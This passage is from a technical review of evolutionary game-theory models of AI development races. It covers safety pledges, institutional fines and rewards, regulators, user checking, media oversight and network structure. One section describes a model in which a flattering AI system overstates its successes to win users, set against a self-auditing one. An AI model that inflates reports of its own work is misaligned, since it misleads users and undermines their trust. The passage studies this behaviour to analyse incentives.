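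| Strategy | Signs? | If the pledge is in force | If there is no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | yes | safe, never punishes | unsafe |
| PS | yes | safe, punishes a rival that breaks the pledge | unsafe |
| AU-in | yes | unsafe | unsafe |
| AS-out | no | – | safe |
| AU-out | no | – | unsafe |

Committing can also cost a fee ε per round, which stands for the options a developer gives up.

Their calculations use 100 developers, s = 1.5 and a punishment with s_β = 1. If punishment harms the punisher only a little (s_α = 0.3), AU-out prevails in the innovation zone, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out at higher risks. The practice that prevails in each zone is therefore the one that is best for developers on average. Without pledges, the same punishment leads to over-regulation in much of the innovation zone. If punishment harms the punisher as much as its target (s_α =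 1), pledges instead reduce unsafe practice in the dilemma zone, where much of it remains under punishment alone. Han and colleagues obtain similar results for selection intensities from 0.1 to 10.

Two PS developers honour their pledge and earn 1 unit each. If either developer is AU-out, there is no pledge, so both act unsafely and each earns s(1 − p_r). PS therefore does better than AU-out exactly when 1 > s(1 − p_r), which is also when safety is better for the group. Nobody needs to know the risk, because developers can tell from payoffs which side of this boundary they are on, provided that the payoffs they copy already reflect the disasters.

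A lone PS developer is also in a much better position than a lone punisher without pledges. It acts unsafely against unsafe rivals and, apart from any fee, earns as much as they do, so it can spread by drift until it meets other PS developers. If the fee is a tenth of what two safe developers earn, PS has the advantage only above a risk of 0.40, compared with 0.33 without a fee.

An institution such as the European Union can take over the punishment. The PS strategy is then removed from the model, and the institution slows any developer that breaks a pledge. If it punished all unsafe developers instead, a speed reduction of 1 would leave them at half the speed of a safe rival. They would lose to that rival at every level of risk, including levels at which risk-taking is preferable in the model. Limiting the punishment to broken pledges avoids this and still improves safety in the dilemma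 zone.

### What pledges require

In the model, signatories notice every violation and respond in the next round. An institution might instead catch only a share q of violators, right after the first round, and slow them enough that they lose the race. A lone violator among honest signatories would then earn about (1 − q) × 2s(1 − p_r), while the others earn 1. At the lower edge of the dilemma zone, where s(1 − p_r) = 1, cheating earns more than complying unless the institution catches at least half of violators. At a risk of 0.6 and s = 1.5, catching one in six is enough, because the risk itself deters most cheating.

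The punishment must also be strong enough, because Han and colleagues find that cheats (AU-in) appear in the population when it is inefficient. Safe signatories that never punish (AS-in) make this worse, since they can replace signatories that do punish (PS) by neutral drift, and AU-in can then exploit them. If an institution reduces speed by only 0.5, an unsafe developer with s = 1.5 slows only to the speed of a safe one, and the improvement in the dilemma zone is smaller. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a violator's public reputation as an additional penalty.

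Finally, for the pledge to work, developers must be free to stay out, and signatories must be willing to be unsafe against those who do. If signatories remained safe against an outsider, the outsider would beat them just as AU beats AS. A company that promises safety whatever its competitors do is therefore playing AS-out, which is much easier to exploit than a conditional pledge.

This conditionality is a problem when there are more than two teams. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results for larger races but leave group pledges to future work. If all developers compete in one race and the pledge requires unanimity, a single refusal leads everyone to develop unsafely. All then earn the same, so copying does not favour pledging over refusing, whatever the risk. A pledge among only the willing developers would avoid the veto, but the signatories would compete against unsafe outsiders.

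The right to refuse also limits how well pledges can protect the public. Developers stay out exactly when risk-taking benefits them as a group, even if most of the damage falls on others. A voluntary pledge solves the problem developers have with one another but does not make them pay for harm to outsiders, whereas a fine could.

Pledges can also cover compensation between firms. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), firms do better if they adopt different technologies, and a firm that agrees to adopt the more profitable one promises to compensate the other firm. A third party can reward firms that keep the agreement or punish those that break it.

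### The smallest incentive that is enough

The speed penalties above cost an institution nothing. A separate series of papers asks how an institution with a limited budget should spend it. These papers are about general cooperation games, not AI. The simplest is the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit and a defector gives nothing. With Z players, a defector always earns more than a cooperator, by

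g = cost + benefit/(Z − 1)

The second term arises because a cooperator cannot benefit from its own donation. This advantage g does not depend on how many players cooperate, which makes exact results possible.

Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, let the institution spend θ per player to raise each cooperator's payoff by θ, or to lower each defector's payoff by θ. Players copy one another by the Fermi rule, and mutations are rare. Cooperation then takes up at least a share ω of the long-run average if

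θ ≥ g + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((Z − 1)β)

The first term cancels the defectors' advantage, which brings cooperation to 50 per cent. The second pays for anything beyond that. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 1.8 and β = 1, the smallest sufficient incentives are

| Players | For 70% cooperation | For 99% cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.32 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 2.60 |
| 50 | 1.05 | 1.13 |

With few players, chance keeps undoing what the incentive achieves, so a high target is expensive. Weak selection has the same effect. For five players and a target of 99 per cent, the incentive has to be 12.9 for β = 0.1 but only 1.56 for β = 10. (In a remark on the formula, Duong and Han state that the required incentive rises with β for targets above one half, but the formula gives the opposite.)

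### The cheapest incentive

The smallest sufficient incentive is not always the cheapest, because the institution's total spending also depends on how long it has to keep paying. The expected total cost of a reward is

E(θ) = ½ × Σ [n(1, i) + n(Z − 1, i)] × iθ

The sum runs from i = 1 to Z − 1, and n(k, i) is the average number of steps the population spends with i cooperators if it starts with k. The formula gives the expected total payment from the appearance of a mutation until one strategy has taken over, averaged over the two possible starts, a lone cooperator and a lone defector. For punishment, Z − i replaces i.

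The main theorem of Duong and Han says that the cheapest incentive depends on whether β exceeds a critical value β*:

- If β is at or below β*, the total cost never falls as θ increases, so the cheapest incentive is the smallest sufficient one.
- If β is above β*, the total cost first rises with θ, then falls, then rises again. The cheapest incentive is either the smallest sufficient one or the one at the bottom of the dip, and the institution has to compare the two.

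They prove that the cost curve has a single dip for populations up to a certain size, and their numerical checks support this up to 100 players. A larger incentive can lower the total cost because it makes cooperation win faster, which can save more than the higher payments add.

An earlier version of the paper, *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations* (2021), gives an example with three players, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.8, for which β* is 5.75. With β = 10 and a target of 70 per cent cooperation, the smallest reward that meets the target is 1.94, at a total cost of 26.4. A reward of 2.16 lowers the total cost to 25.6 and raises cooperation to more than 99 per cent. With 50 players, β* is 3.04.

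Selection intensity (β) also determines when an institution can stop paying cooperators. In *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation*, Han and Tran-Thanh (2018) reward cooperators only while there are at most t of them. In their example with 100 players and β = 0.1, 99 per cent cooperation requires t to be at least 30 if the reward is 5, and at least 4 if it is 40. Spending is often lowest at an intermediate t. Stopping too early lets defection return and wastes the earlier payments, but once about 90 per cent of players cooperate, the last defectors can often disappear by chance without further rewards. At β = 1, players copy defectors, who earn more, too reliably for this to happen, so the institution has to keep paying until everyone cooperates.

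### Rewards or fines

Duong and Han also prove that rewards cost the institution less than punishment when θ is below g, because defectors prevail and there are few cooperators to reward. When θ is above g, punishment costs less because there are few defectors to punish. Any cooperation target over 50 per cent requires θ to be above g, so punishment is the cheaper way to reach it. With five players and very strong selection, a takeover costs 38.5θ with rewards and 29.2θ with punishment.

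The true cost gap between rewards and punishment is probably much wider. The calculation gives equal weight to takeovers that start with a lone cooperator and those that start with a lone defector, although a successful incentive makes takeovers from a lone defector far more common. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (2024) starts with no cooperators. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, weight the two starts by how often each occurs in the long run. With five players and strong selection, this weighting gives a cost of 25θ for rewards, and the same reasoning gives 6.25θ for punishment. Punishment costs less because the institution punishes one defector instead of paying four cooperators.

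All these formulas also exclude periods when everyone uses the same strategy, which make up nearly all the time if mutations are rare. A reward scheme that continued while everyone cooperated would have to pay every player indefinitely, whereas punishment costs nothing when there is nobody to punish. *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, by Duong, Durbac and Han, combines the two in a scheme where the institution pays for whichever incentive is cheaper at the time.

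The ranking changes if the aim is to maximise welfare instead of minimising the budget. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) defines welfare as the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending. A reward transfers the institution's spending to the recipient, less any losses in delivery, whereas punishment leaves both the institution and the punished player worse off. Under ordinary conditions, rewards nearly always produced higher welfare than punishment, and the best level of punishment was often zero. To find a case in which some punishment was worthwhile, Nguyen and colleagues used a benefit 25 times the cost of cooperating.

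They also prove that if spending θ raises a cooperator's payoff by aθ, the welfare-maximising reward is either zero or close to g/a, the amount that just cancels the defectors' advantage. This theorem is a poor guide for a regulator because it adds up welfare over all the steps of a takeover instead of averaging it over time. A takeover lasts longest when neither strategy has an advantage, and the extra steps raise the total. With 100 players, a = 1 and very strong selection, a reward of exactly g gives a total 1.7 times as high as a slightly larger reward, even though the larger reward would make cooperation nearly permanent.

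### Applying the theorems to AI developers

In an AI race, the advantage of unsafe developers changes with the number of safe ones. Duong and colleagues show that the formula for the smallest sufficient incentive still holds for any two-strategy game if g is the defectors' average advantage over all mixed populations. The formula can therefore give the size of a fine in the short race.

In the basic race with a disaster risk of 0.6, a detection probability of 0.5, s = 1.5 and the published values for the prize, revenue and safety cost, the average advantage of AU over AS is 19.5 units per round with 100 developers and 29.0 with five. For β = 0.1, keeping the industry safe 99 per cent of the time requires a flat fine of 20 units per round with 100 developers and about 40 with five. A developer in an all-safe industry earns 51 units per round, so the fine needed with five developers is a large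 share of what each could earn by being safe.

Duong and colleagues could not obtain an exact formula for the total cost once the advantage varies, except at very weak or very strong selection, and they search for the cheapest incentive numerically. The shape of the cost curve also depends on the type of game. In their prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the better choice, the cost under strong selection rises, falls and rises again. In their stag hunt, where each strategy does best against itself, it rises to a peak, drops sharply and then levels off. The short race is a prisoner's dilemma at disaster risks between 0.33 and 0.67 and a stag hunt between 0.67 and 0.78, so a regulator unsure of the risk would not know which curve applies.

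Adding conditional safety or pledges would create more than two strategies, and the long-run share of safe practice would depend on every pair of them. The target would also need rethinking, because more safety does not always benefit developers in the race model, whereas more cooperation in a donation game always benefits the group.

The theorems assume that the institution knows how many players cooperate and can tell which ones they are. The institution also needs to know β. Researchers can estimate β in behavioural experiments, but nobody in this literature has measured it for AI companies. Players may misjudge one another's success. *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (2026) allows for such mistakes and uses optimal control, a method for choosing a policy that can vary over time, to find the cheapest mix of rewards and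 punishments that raises cooperation to a chosen level.

Han and Tran-Thanh take the institution's budget as given and note that contributing to it is itself a social dilemma. The models may overstate this problem for fines on AI companies, because they treat every punishment as an expense for the institution and include no income from it. A real regulator would collect the fines, and its main expense would be finding out which companies had been unsafe.

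## Models with users, regulators, auditors and media

In the models so far, only developers adapt. These models include fines and rewards in the payoffs but leave out the work and cost of detecting unsafe practice. Several papers also give users and regulators strategies and let them adapt alongside the developers.

### Copying within separate populations

Each group is a separate population whose members copy only one another, so a user can imitate another user who did well, but not a developer. Payoffs, however, come from encounters between members of different groups. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator drawn at random.

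In the small-mutation limit, only one population changes at a time. While a new practice spreads or dies out among developers, all users and all regulators keep their current behaviour. A developer's earnings depend only on these other groups, so the new practice has the same payoff advantage g over the old one however many developers have adopted it. Every γ is therefore exp(−βg), and the short fixation formula for constant relative fitness applies, with r = exp(βg).

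The sign of g alone determines which practice spreads more easily, so the one-third law is not needed. Spite has no effect because developers cannot lower one another's earnings. This simplification also removes the race between developers, which Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge their model does not fully capture.

Population size still affects how reliably the better practice wins. As in the earlier examples with constant fitness, a slightly worse practice almost never takes over among 100 developers, but among five the outcome depends mostly on chance. Alalawi and colleagues use 100 of each kind of actor, and their clear-cut results would be much noisier with only a handful of AI regulators.

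### Regulators who gain by doing nothing

In this model, a user either trusts and adopts an AI system or stays away. A developer is safe or unsafe, and a regulator either enforces the rules or is lax. With the values that Alalawi and colleagues use for cheap regulation, the three parties earn the following when the user adopts:

| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
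|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4μ | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lax | 4μ | 4 | 4 |

The factor μ measures what an unsafe system is worth to its user compared with a safe one, and is negative if the unsafe system does the user more harm than good. If the user does not use the system, a safe developer and an enforcing regulator each lose the 0.5 units they spent, and everyone else earns nothing.

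A lax regulator earns more than an enforcing one in every row. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, developers stop taking precautions, and users adopt the unsafe systems only if μ is positive. Raising the fine on unsafe developers does not help, because regulators no longer impose it.

Alalawi and colleagues first let the government pay regulators a bonus for each unsafe developer they catch. If all users trust, enforcing then beats being lax when

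share of unsafe developers × (bonus − cost of punishing) > cost of enforcing

Punishing lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.5 here, so with a bonus of 2, a regulator does better by enforcing as long as more than a third of developers are unsafe. But enforcement makes developers safe, and regulators become lax once there is nobody to catch. Unsafe developers then return and the cycle starts again, so safe development is never permanent, however large the bonus.

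Alalawi and colleagues list one permanent safe state for negative μ, in which users trust, developers are safe and regulators are lax. This appears to be a mistake, because an unsafe developer in that state would save the cost of precautions and pay no fine. The paper's own formula also gives unsafe practice a positive growth rate there.

### Users who discriminate between regulators

The second remedy works through the users. Alalawi and colleagues replace the trusting user with one who adopts a system only if its regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses its whole income, which in this model arises only when users adopt. The state in which users trust, developers are safe and regulators enforce is stable under two conditions:

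- the fine on an unsafe developer exceeds the cost of safety (1.5 against 0.5);
- the regulator's income from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcing (4 against 0.5).

A regulator that became lax in this state would lose 3.5 units per encounter. Under the small-mutation method, with μ = −0.2 and no bonus, the population is in the safe state more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Discriminating users can also start the process. When all regulators are lax, these users adopt nothing, so they get the same payoff as users who never adopt. They can therefore spread by neutral drift, as developers who sign conditional pledges can. Once discriminating users are common, an enforcing regulator attracts all the business.

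The second condition fails if enforcement is expensive. When it costs 5 units, more than the income of 4, Alalawi and colleagues find that discriminating users cannot sustain safe development. If unsafe systems are of some use (μ above zero), these users even reduce adoption, because they refuse systems that no regulator has vetted. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible because evaluators of frontier systems compete with developers for computing hardware and skilled staff. They recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess risks and subsidise promising evaluators.

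The result depends on which strategies the model allows users. They can discriminate or never adopt, but they cannot trust unconditionally. In the safe state, users who trusted unconditionally would earn the same 4 units as discriminating users and could replace them by drift. Regulators could then become lax without losing business. If the model also allows unconditional trust, the share of time in the safe state drops from over 99.9 to about 49 per cent (for μ = −0.2 and no bonus), and for 38 per cent of the time users adopt nothing while developers are unsafe and regulators lax. The model also assumes that looking up a regulator's reputation does not reduce a user's payoff. If it did, unconditional trust would earn more than discrimination once regulators were reliable.

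The mechanism's other weakness is that it depends on regulators losing income when their reputation suffers. A private certifier does lose customers, but a public authority with a fixed budget keeps its income, so the mechanism would give it no reason to enforce. Users must also be able to tell which regulator examined which system, so Alalawi and colleagues call for a register of models.

### Paying private regulators

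In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han study how a government should pay private regulators so that they do their job well. These regulators operate in a regulatory market, where the government sets targets and licenses the regulators, and every AI company has to use one of them.

A high-quality regulator invests in staff and tools and detects an unsafe company with probability p_h, while a low-quality one invests nothing and detects none. The investment leaves a high-quality regulator with a net loss of 1 per company before any government payment, while a low-quality one breaks even. Companies see their regulator's quality before they act, so they can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality regulator. The populations contain 50 regulators and 50 companies, with β = 0.02.

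The third kind of company matters most, because its behaviour depends on the regulator. If the government can pay F per company, regulators of such companies earn

| Government pays F | High-quality regulator | Low-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|
| to every regulator | F − 1 | F |
| only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| unless the regulator missed an unsafe company | F − 1 | 0 |

A flat payment rewards regulators for saving money. A bounty incentive, which pays regulators for catching unsafe practice, fails as the bonus did in the previous model, because a regulator that deters unsafe practice has nothing to catch. Only the vigilant incentive favours the high-quality regulator, provided that F is more than 1. Like the discriminating users, it pays the regulator while all is well and stops when the regulator has been negligent.

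The table assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a share q of them, a low-quality regulator still earns (1 − q)F on average, and a high-quality regulator earns more only when qF is more than 1. A government that discovers one miss in four therefore has to offer more than 4 units instead of more than 1. For this reason, the paper argues that regulatory markets need a government with a strong monitoring capacity of its own.

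Good regulators help only if they detect unsafe companies often enough to change what companies do. The companies compete in the short race of the earlier sections, so their payoffs depend on one another and risk dominance applies again. Suppose that unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast and that a company caught by its regulator has to stop completely. At a disaster risk of 0.6, safe practice is then risk-dominant in a large population if regulators detect at least 24 per cent of unsafe companies. At a risk of 0.33, the lower edge of the dilemma zone, they need to detect 45 per cent.

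A regulator that detects 56 per cent of unsafe development would suppress it even at a risk of 0.1, where risk-taking is beneficial in the race model. Bova and colleagues therefore advise against very generous payments, except where AI systems could do great harm to outsiders. They also find that, when nobody knows the true risk, a regulatory market balances risk reduction against over-regulation better than direct government regulation does.

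The model matches companies with regulators, although the proposal lets companies choose their regulator. This assumption favours the market, because a company that wants to cut corners would presumably look for a low-quality regulator, and this demand could keep such regulators in business even under a vigilant incentive.

### Users who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* (March 2026) leaves out the regulator as a player and keeps only its fine. A user and a developer meet for r rounds. The user can check in each round whether the developer has been safe, at a cost k per check, and the paper defines trust as checking less often. There are five user strategies:

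- Always adopt, without checking.
- Never adopt.
- Tit-for-tat: adopt at first, check every round, and stop adopting after unsafe behaviour.
- Trusting tit-for-tat: the same, but after three safe rounds in a row check only a quarter of the time.
- Distrusting tit-for-tat: the same as tit-for-tat, but after three unsafe rounds in a row stay away and check only a quarter of the time.

With ten rounds, a benefit of 4 from a safe system and μ = −0.2, users earn the following per round:

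| User strategy | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4 − k | −0.08 − k |
| Trusting tit-for-tat | 4 − 0.475k | −0.08 − k |
| Distrusting tit-for-tat | 4 − k | −0.08 − 0.475k |

A safe developer earns 4 from each adopter, minus a safety cost of 0.5. Against users who always adopt, an unsafe developer earns 4 minus the fine, so safety earns more only if the fine is higher than the cost of safety. Against users who check, an unsafe developer makes one sale in ten rounds. A safe developer then earns 3.5 per round and an unsafe one at most 0.4, even without a fine, so checking can replace punishment. The paper's own condition implies that the longer the relationship, the more an unsafe developer loses when a checking user leaves. This contradicts the paper's remark that long relationships keep unsafe practice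 attractive unless penalties grow with them.

It is hard to keep users checking because, once developers are safe, users who always adopt earn the most and spread. If the fine is small, developers then become unsafe and users stop adopting. To leave this state, some users must start checking again, at a loss. In a population of 100 with β = 0.1, a lone distrusting tit-for-tat user has about a 0.5 per cent chance of taking over from users who never adopt if k is 0.1, and about 0.02 per cent if k is 1.

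In the finite-population results, developers comply and users mostly adopt without checking when the fine roughly matches or exceeds the cost of safety. The two strategies in which users vary their checking become dominant only when a check costs less than about 0.2, but including them raises adoption at every checking cost the paper examines.

For the smallest fine it examines, 0.1, the paper compares three ways of modelling change, and they give different results for how high the cost of checking, k, can be before safety collapses. In the small-mutation limit, developers are safe about 75 per cent of the time at k = 0.1 and about 4 per cent at k = 1. The replicator equation, started from an even mix of strategies, leads to full safety when k is low, to repeated swings between safe and unsafe development at k = 0.5, and to collapse at k = 1. In the third version, 100 users and 100 developers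 learn by trial and error from their own experience instead of copying others. Safe development survives at k = 1 and disappears at k = 2. If they try random actions ten times as often, 56 per cent of developers are still safe at k = 2.

The paper attributes the difference to diversity. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, frequent exploration keeps some checking users in the population, and even a minority of them greatly reduces what an unsafe developer can earn. The small-mutation limit rules out such a minority by assumption, so a government that relied on that limit might think users' vigilance more fragile than it is. The replicator result for low-cost checking probably makes vigilance look more robust than it is. With so small a fine, full safety cannot last if checking has any cost, because the share of users who always adopt keeps growing. Once they exceed about 89 per cent of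 users, unsafe practice becomes profitable again.

### News coverage as a check

Few users can inspect an AI system, so most would have to rely on someone else's report. Alalawi and colleagues suggest adding academics and commentators as another population to inform users about regulators. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* models users and developers without a formal regulator, using bad publicity to punish unsafe developers. It finds that media coverage can lead to safe development and wide adoption, unless reports are too unreliable or the cost of either following the news or developing safely is too high.

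Suppose, with the payoffs used above, that users adopt a system only if the press calls it safe, and that the press is right with probability q. A safe developer then earns 4q − 0.5 and an unsafe one earns 4(1 − q). The safe developer earns more if q is above about 0.56, so reporting that is only slightly more accurate than chance gives developers an incentive to be safe, as long as users act on it.

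But users have little reason to follow the news when most developers are safe. If following it costs 0.1 and μ is −0.2, more than 12.5 per cent of developers must be unsafe before a user who reads perfectly accurate reports does better than one who always adopts. If the reports are right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to about 45 per cent, because readers also miss out on safe systems that the press has wrongly criticised. News coverage alone would therefore tend to leave some unsafe developers in the market, whereas a fine does not depend on readers' attention in this way.

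Treating journalists as a population raises the question of who pays for their work. Investigating a developer costs more than repeating its press release, so a journalist is tempted to skip the investigation, much as a lax regulator is. The open questions in Han and colleagues' 2026 review of social physics include how highly publicised failures change developers' incentives.

### Choosing between an audited and a flattering AI

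*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models selection among users only. They choose between two AI systems and copy one another's choices by the Fermi rule. One system, an extreme version of an AI trained on human approval, does whatever makes users feel that it has fulfilled their request. The other audits itself before acting.

The audit scores each possible action on four kinds of harm (greed, ego, aggression and deceit) and adds up the weighted scores. The system can also ask the user questions or propose a modified request, and it finally takes the action with the lowest total. Because the options always include refusing and doing exactly what the user asked, the system never does more harm than either of these, by the audit's own score.

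At first, users prefer the flattering system because it overstates its successes, while the audited one seems slow and evasive. As more people use the audited system, word spreads about how both actually perform. In the games that Lewis-Sandy considers, the audited system is at a disadvantage when its share of users is below a threshold X* and at an advantage above it, which gives two stable states.

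Population size enters through what Lewis-Sandy calls the effective size of the community, N_c. It counts independent sources of experience, so a million users who all repeat the same few stories have a small N_c. The paper derives a window:

- N_c should be larger than 1/(½ − X*). If the threshold is 40 per cent, that means more than ten.
- N_c should also be small enough for chance to carry the community over the threshold in time. Users draw on a resource that runs out, such as money or patience, and the average wait for a successful switch grows exponentially with N_c. Doubling the resource therefore raises the upper limit only by a fixed number of users.

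The upper limit arises because, as usual in games with two stable states, a lone user of the better system almost never starts a takeover in a large population. Lewis-Sandy describes the window as exact, but the proofs show only that a community inside it qualifies. The lower limit, for instance, is not necessary. With two users, the only mixed state is an even split, where the audited system has the advantage whenever X* is below one half.

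Lewis-Sandy checked much of the mathematics in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The verified results include the fixation formula, the condition for the audited system to fix more easily than its rival, the lower limit on N_c and the bound behind the upper limit. Three things enter as assumptions instead:

- The audited system's payoff advantages at the shares X and 1 − X add up to at least zero. This is the condition that makes it the favourite, and Lean confirms criteria for it only for four families of distributions of how readily users notice others' experience.
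- The payoff advantage changes smoothly enough with X and crosses zero cleanly at X*.
- A standard approximation gives the exact growth of the waiting time. The window does not depend on it.

The computer check guarantees that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it doesn't test whether users behave as assumed. In the model, what people learn depends on how many already use the audited system. If scandals about the flattering system drove people away from it, they could start switching to the audited system even if nobody used it yet.

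The part of the paper most relevant to regulation, which is not on the list of verified results, concerns an audit whose weights differ from the community's values. Such an audit can certify every action as harmless while the system does a kind of damage that the audit gives little weight. Users would still adopt the system if it were useful enough to them personally. In Lewis-Sandy's example, its extra usefulness has to be about 0.8 times the amount by which the flattering system can overstate its success. Once everyone uses it, there are no non-users left for comparison, and nothing in the model corrects the error. The regulators in the earlier models don't have this problem, because those models define unsafe development in advance.

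### Infinite populations and typical outcomes

Many models with three parties leave out chance and use one replicator equation per population. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) cites examples about emergency supplies, low-carbon power grids and pollution control. In these models, the outcome often depends on where the populations start. The small-mutation method instead takes a long-run average, which is the same for every starting point.

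The replicator equations and the small-mutation method can contradict each other. They do so in the model of Alalawi and colleagues when the bonus for catching unsafe developers is 2 and μ = −0.2. If users trust, the replicator equations make developers and regulators cycle around a point where two thirds of developers are safe and one third of regulators enforce, which are also the averages over a full cycle. Trusting then earns a user 2.4 units per encounter on average, so trust can last indefinitely if enough users trust at the start. The small-mutation method predicts that about 98 per cent of the time nobody trusts, because it forces the cycle through a state in which every developer is unsafe and users stop trusting. After that, neither developers nor regulators have a reason to improve.

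The replicator version seems more realistic for a large and varied industry, since some developers will always be safe. With only a few developers, it is easy to imagine all of them cutting corners for a time, which might be enough to destroy users' trust.

Alalawi and colleagues describe the cycle as a stable limit cycle, which would pull in nearby paths, but a theorem by Song and colleagues contradicts this. If two populations earn their payoffs only from encounters with each other, a mixed state never attracts them. At most it is the centre of a set of closed loops, and the starting point determines which loop the populations follow. A regulator could not rely on the swings dying down, and in a finite population chance would gradually move the system from one loop to another.

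Song and colleagues also asked how common stable outcomes are in general. They generated a million games with two strategies per population and encounters both within and between populations, drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution. The table gives the share of games with each feature.

| | Two populations | Three populations |
|---|---|---|
| No stable state | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Exactly one stable state | 64.7% | 57.3% |
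| Two or more stable states | 34.6% | 41.4% |
| A state where every population is mixed | 21.6% | 9.2% |
| Such a state, and it is stable | 5.4% | 1.0% |

A random game with three populations has about 1.5 stable states on average. More than two in five of these games have several, so a forecast that uses the payoffs but not the starting point would often be wrong. In about two thirds of the stable states, each population uses a single strategy. The small-mutation method can represent only these states, so it leaves out the remaining third, in which at least one population permanently keeps a mix of strategies.

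When two populations interact only with each other, the results of Song and colleagues imply that three quarters of random games have one stable state, one eighth have two, and one eighth have none and cycle forever. These figures are a benchmark for when nothing is known about the payoffs, but regulation involves more specific incentives. Regulators who earn a bonus for catching unsafe developers want to enforce when developers are unsafe, and developers want to be unsafe when regulators are lax. As long as users trust, these incentives produce the cycle whenever the bonus covers the regulator's costs and the fine exceeds the cost of safety. The cycle is therefore the normal case for regulators who depend on these bonuses, although it occurs in only one eighth of random games. The figures for three populations apply less directly, because Song and colleagues consider encounters between two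 players at a time, whereas a fine in the model of Alalawi and colleagues requires a user, a developer and a regulator to meet at once.

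## Simulations with networks and unequal developers

The formulas so far assume a well-mixed population, in which every developer competes with all the others and may copy any of them, so only the number of safe developers matters. If developers compete with and copy only some of the others, it also matters which ones are safe. Suppose five developers form a ring and each competes with its two neighbours, with the payoffs of the first section's matrix. Two safe developers get an average payoff of 2 each if they are neighbours, but only 1 if they are not, because all their rivals are then unsafe.

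For each number of safe developers, the fixation formula uses one probability that the number rises and one that it falls. In the ring, however, these probabilities also depend on how the safe developers are arranged, so an exact calculation has to follow every arrangement separately. There are 32 arrangements for five developers and about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000.

### The Moran process on a graph

In *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (2005), Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak moved the Moran process onto a network. The first draw still picks a player to copy with probability proportional to fitness, but the copy replaces one of that player's neighbours. They call a position hot if copies often replace its occupant and cold if they rarely do. A position's temperature is the sum, over its neighbours, of the probability that a neighbour's copy goes there if that neighbour is picked.

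Their isothermal theorem states that a practice with constant relative fitness r has the same fixation probability as in a well-mixed population if and only if all positions have the same temperature. Rings and square lattices meet this condition. *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* sketches the reason, which is that the number of players using the practice is always r times as likely to rise as to fall. If all players have equally many links, then along any link between players with different practices, this practice spreads r times as often as the other. The arrangement of the network changes how many such links there are, but not this ratio.

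In a star, one hub has a link to every other player, and the others have no other links. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary amplifiers*, a page of an online guide to evolutionary dynamics, explains that a practice can spread from one outer player to another only by first capturing the hub and then leaving it. It has an advantage of r at both steps, so its overall advantage is about r², which takes the place of r in the earlier formula for constant fitness:

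ρ ≈ (1 − 1/r²) / (1 − 1/r^(2Z))

For r = 1.1 and Z = 100, this gives a fixation probability of 17.4 per cent (17.0 per cent by exact calculation), compared with 9.1 per cent in a well-mixed population. Lieberman and colleagues call such networks amplifiers of selection, because they make advantageous practices more likely to take over and disadvantageous ones less likely. The effect is small in small populations. With five players, the star raises the probability only from 24.0 to 25.3 per cent.

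Other networks suppress selection. If influence flows outward from a single leader who copies nobody, a practice can take over only if it starts with the leader. A practice that starts with one randomly chosen developer therefore takes over with probability 1/Z, however good or bad it is.

### Who moves first

These results depend on the order of the two draws. The Moran process first draws the player to be copied, then the player to be replaced, which biologists call birth-death updating. In death-birth updating, a random player first gives up its practice, then copies a neighbour chosen with probability proportional to fitness. Death-birth updating seems more natural for a company that reviews its safety practices and then looks at what its rivals do. The pairwise comparison process also starts by picking the player who may change.

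The next table gives exact fixation probabilities for a practice with a 10 per cent advantage among 100 players. In the pairwise comparison process, this advantage means players are 1.1 times as likely to switch to the practice as away from it.

| Process | Well-mixed | Star, practice starts at the hub | Star, practice starts elsewhere | Star, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 9.1% | 0.2% | 17.2% | 17.0% |
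| Death-birth | 9.0% | 52% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Pairwise comparison | 9.1% | 55% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Under birth-death updating, the 99 outer players constantly replace the hub's practice with their own, so a practice that starts at the hub almost always disappears. In the other two processes, the outer players can copy only the hub, and the hub seldom changes, so the hub's practice largely decides the outcome and its merit hardly matters. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* classifies the star as an amplifier of selection under birth-death updating and a suppressor under death-birth updating.

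The chance of a takeover also depends on where new practices arise. Under birth-death updating, it falls from 17.0 to about 0.4 per cent if new practices arise as copying errors instead of at random positions, because nearly all copying errors appear at the hub.

The isothermal theorem has the same limitation. In *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes*, Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2015) proved that under death-birth updating it holds exactly only for mutants that differ in how often they are replaced. According to *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating*, it holds approximately for mutants that differ in how often they are copied when selection is weak, and amplifiers are rare under death-birth updating.

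### The AI race on four networks

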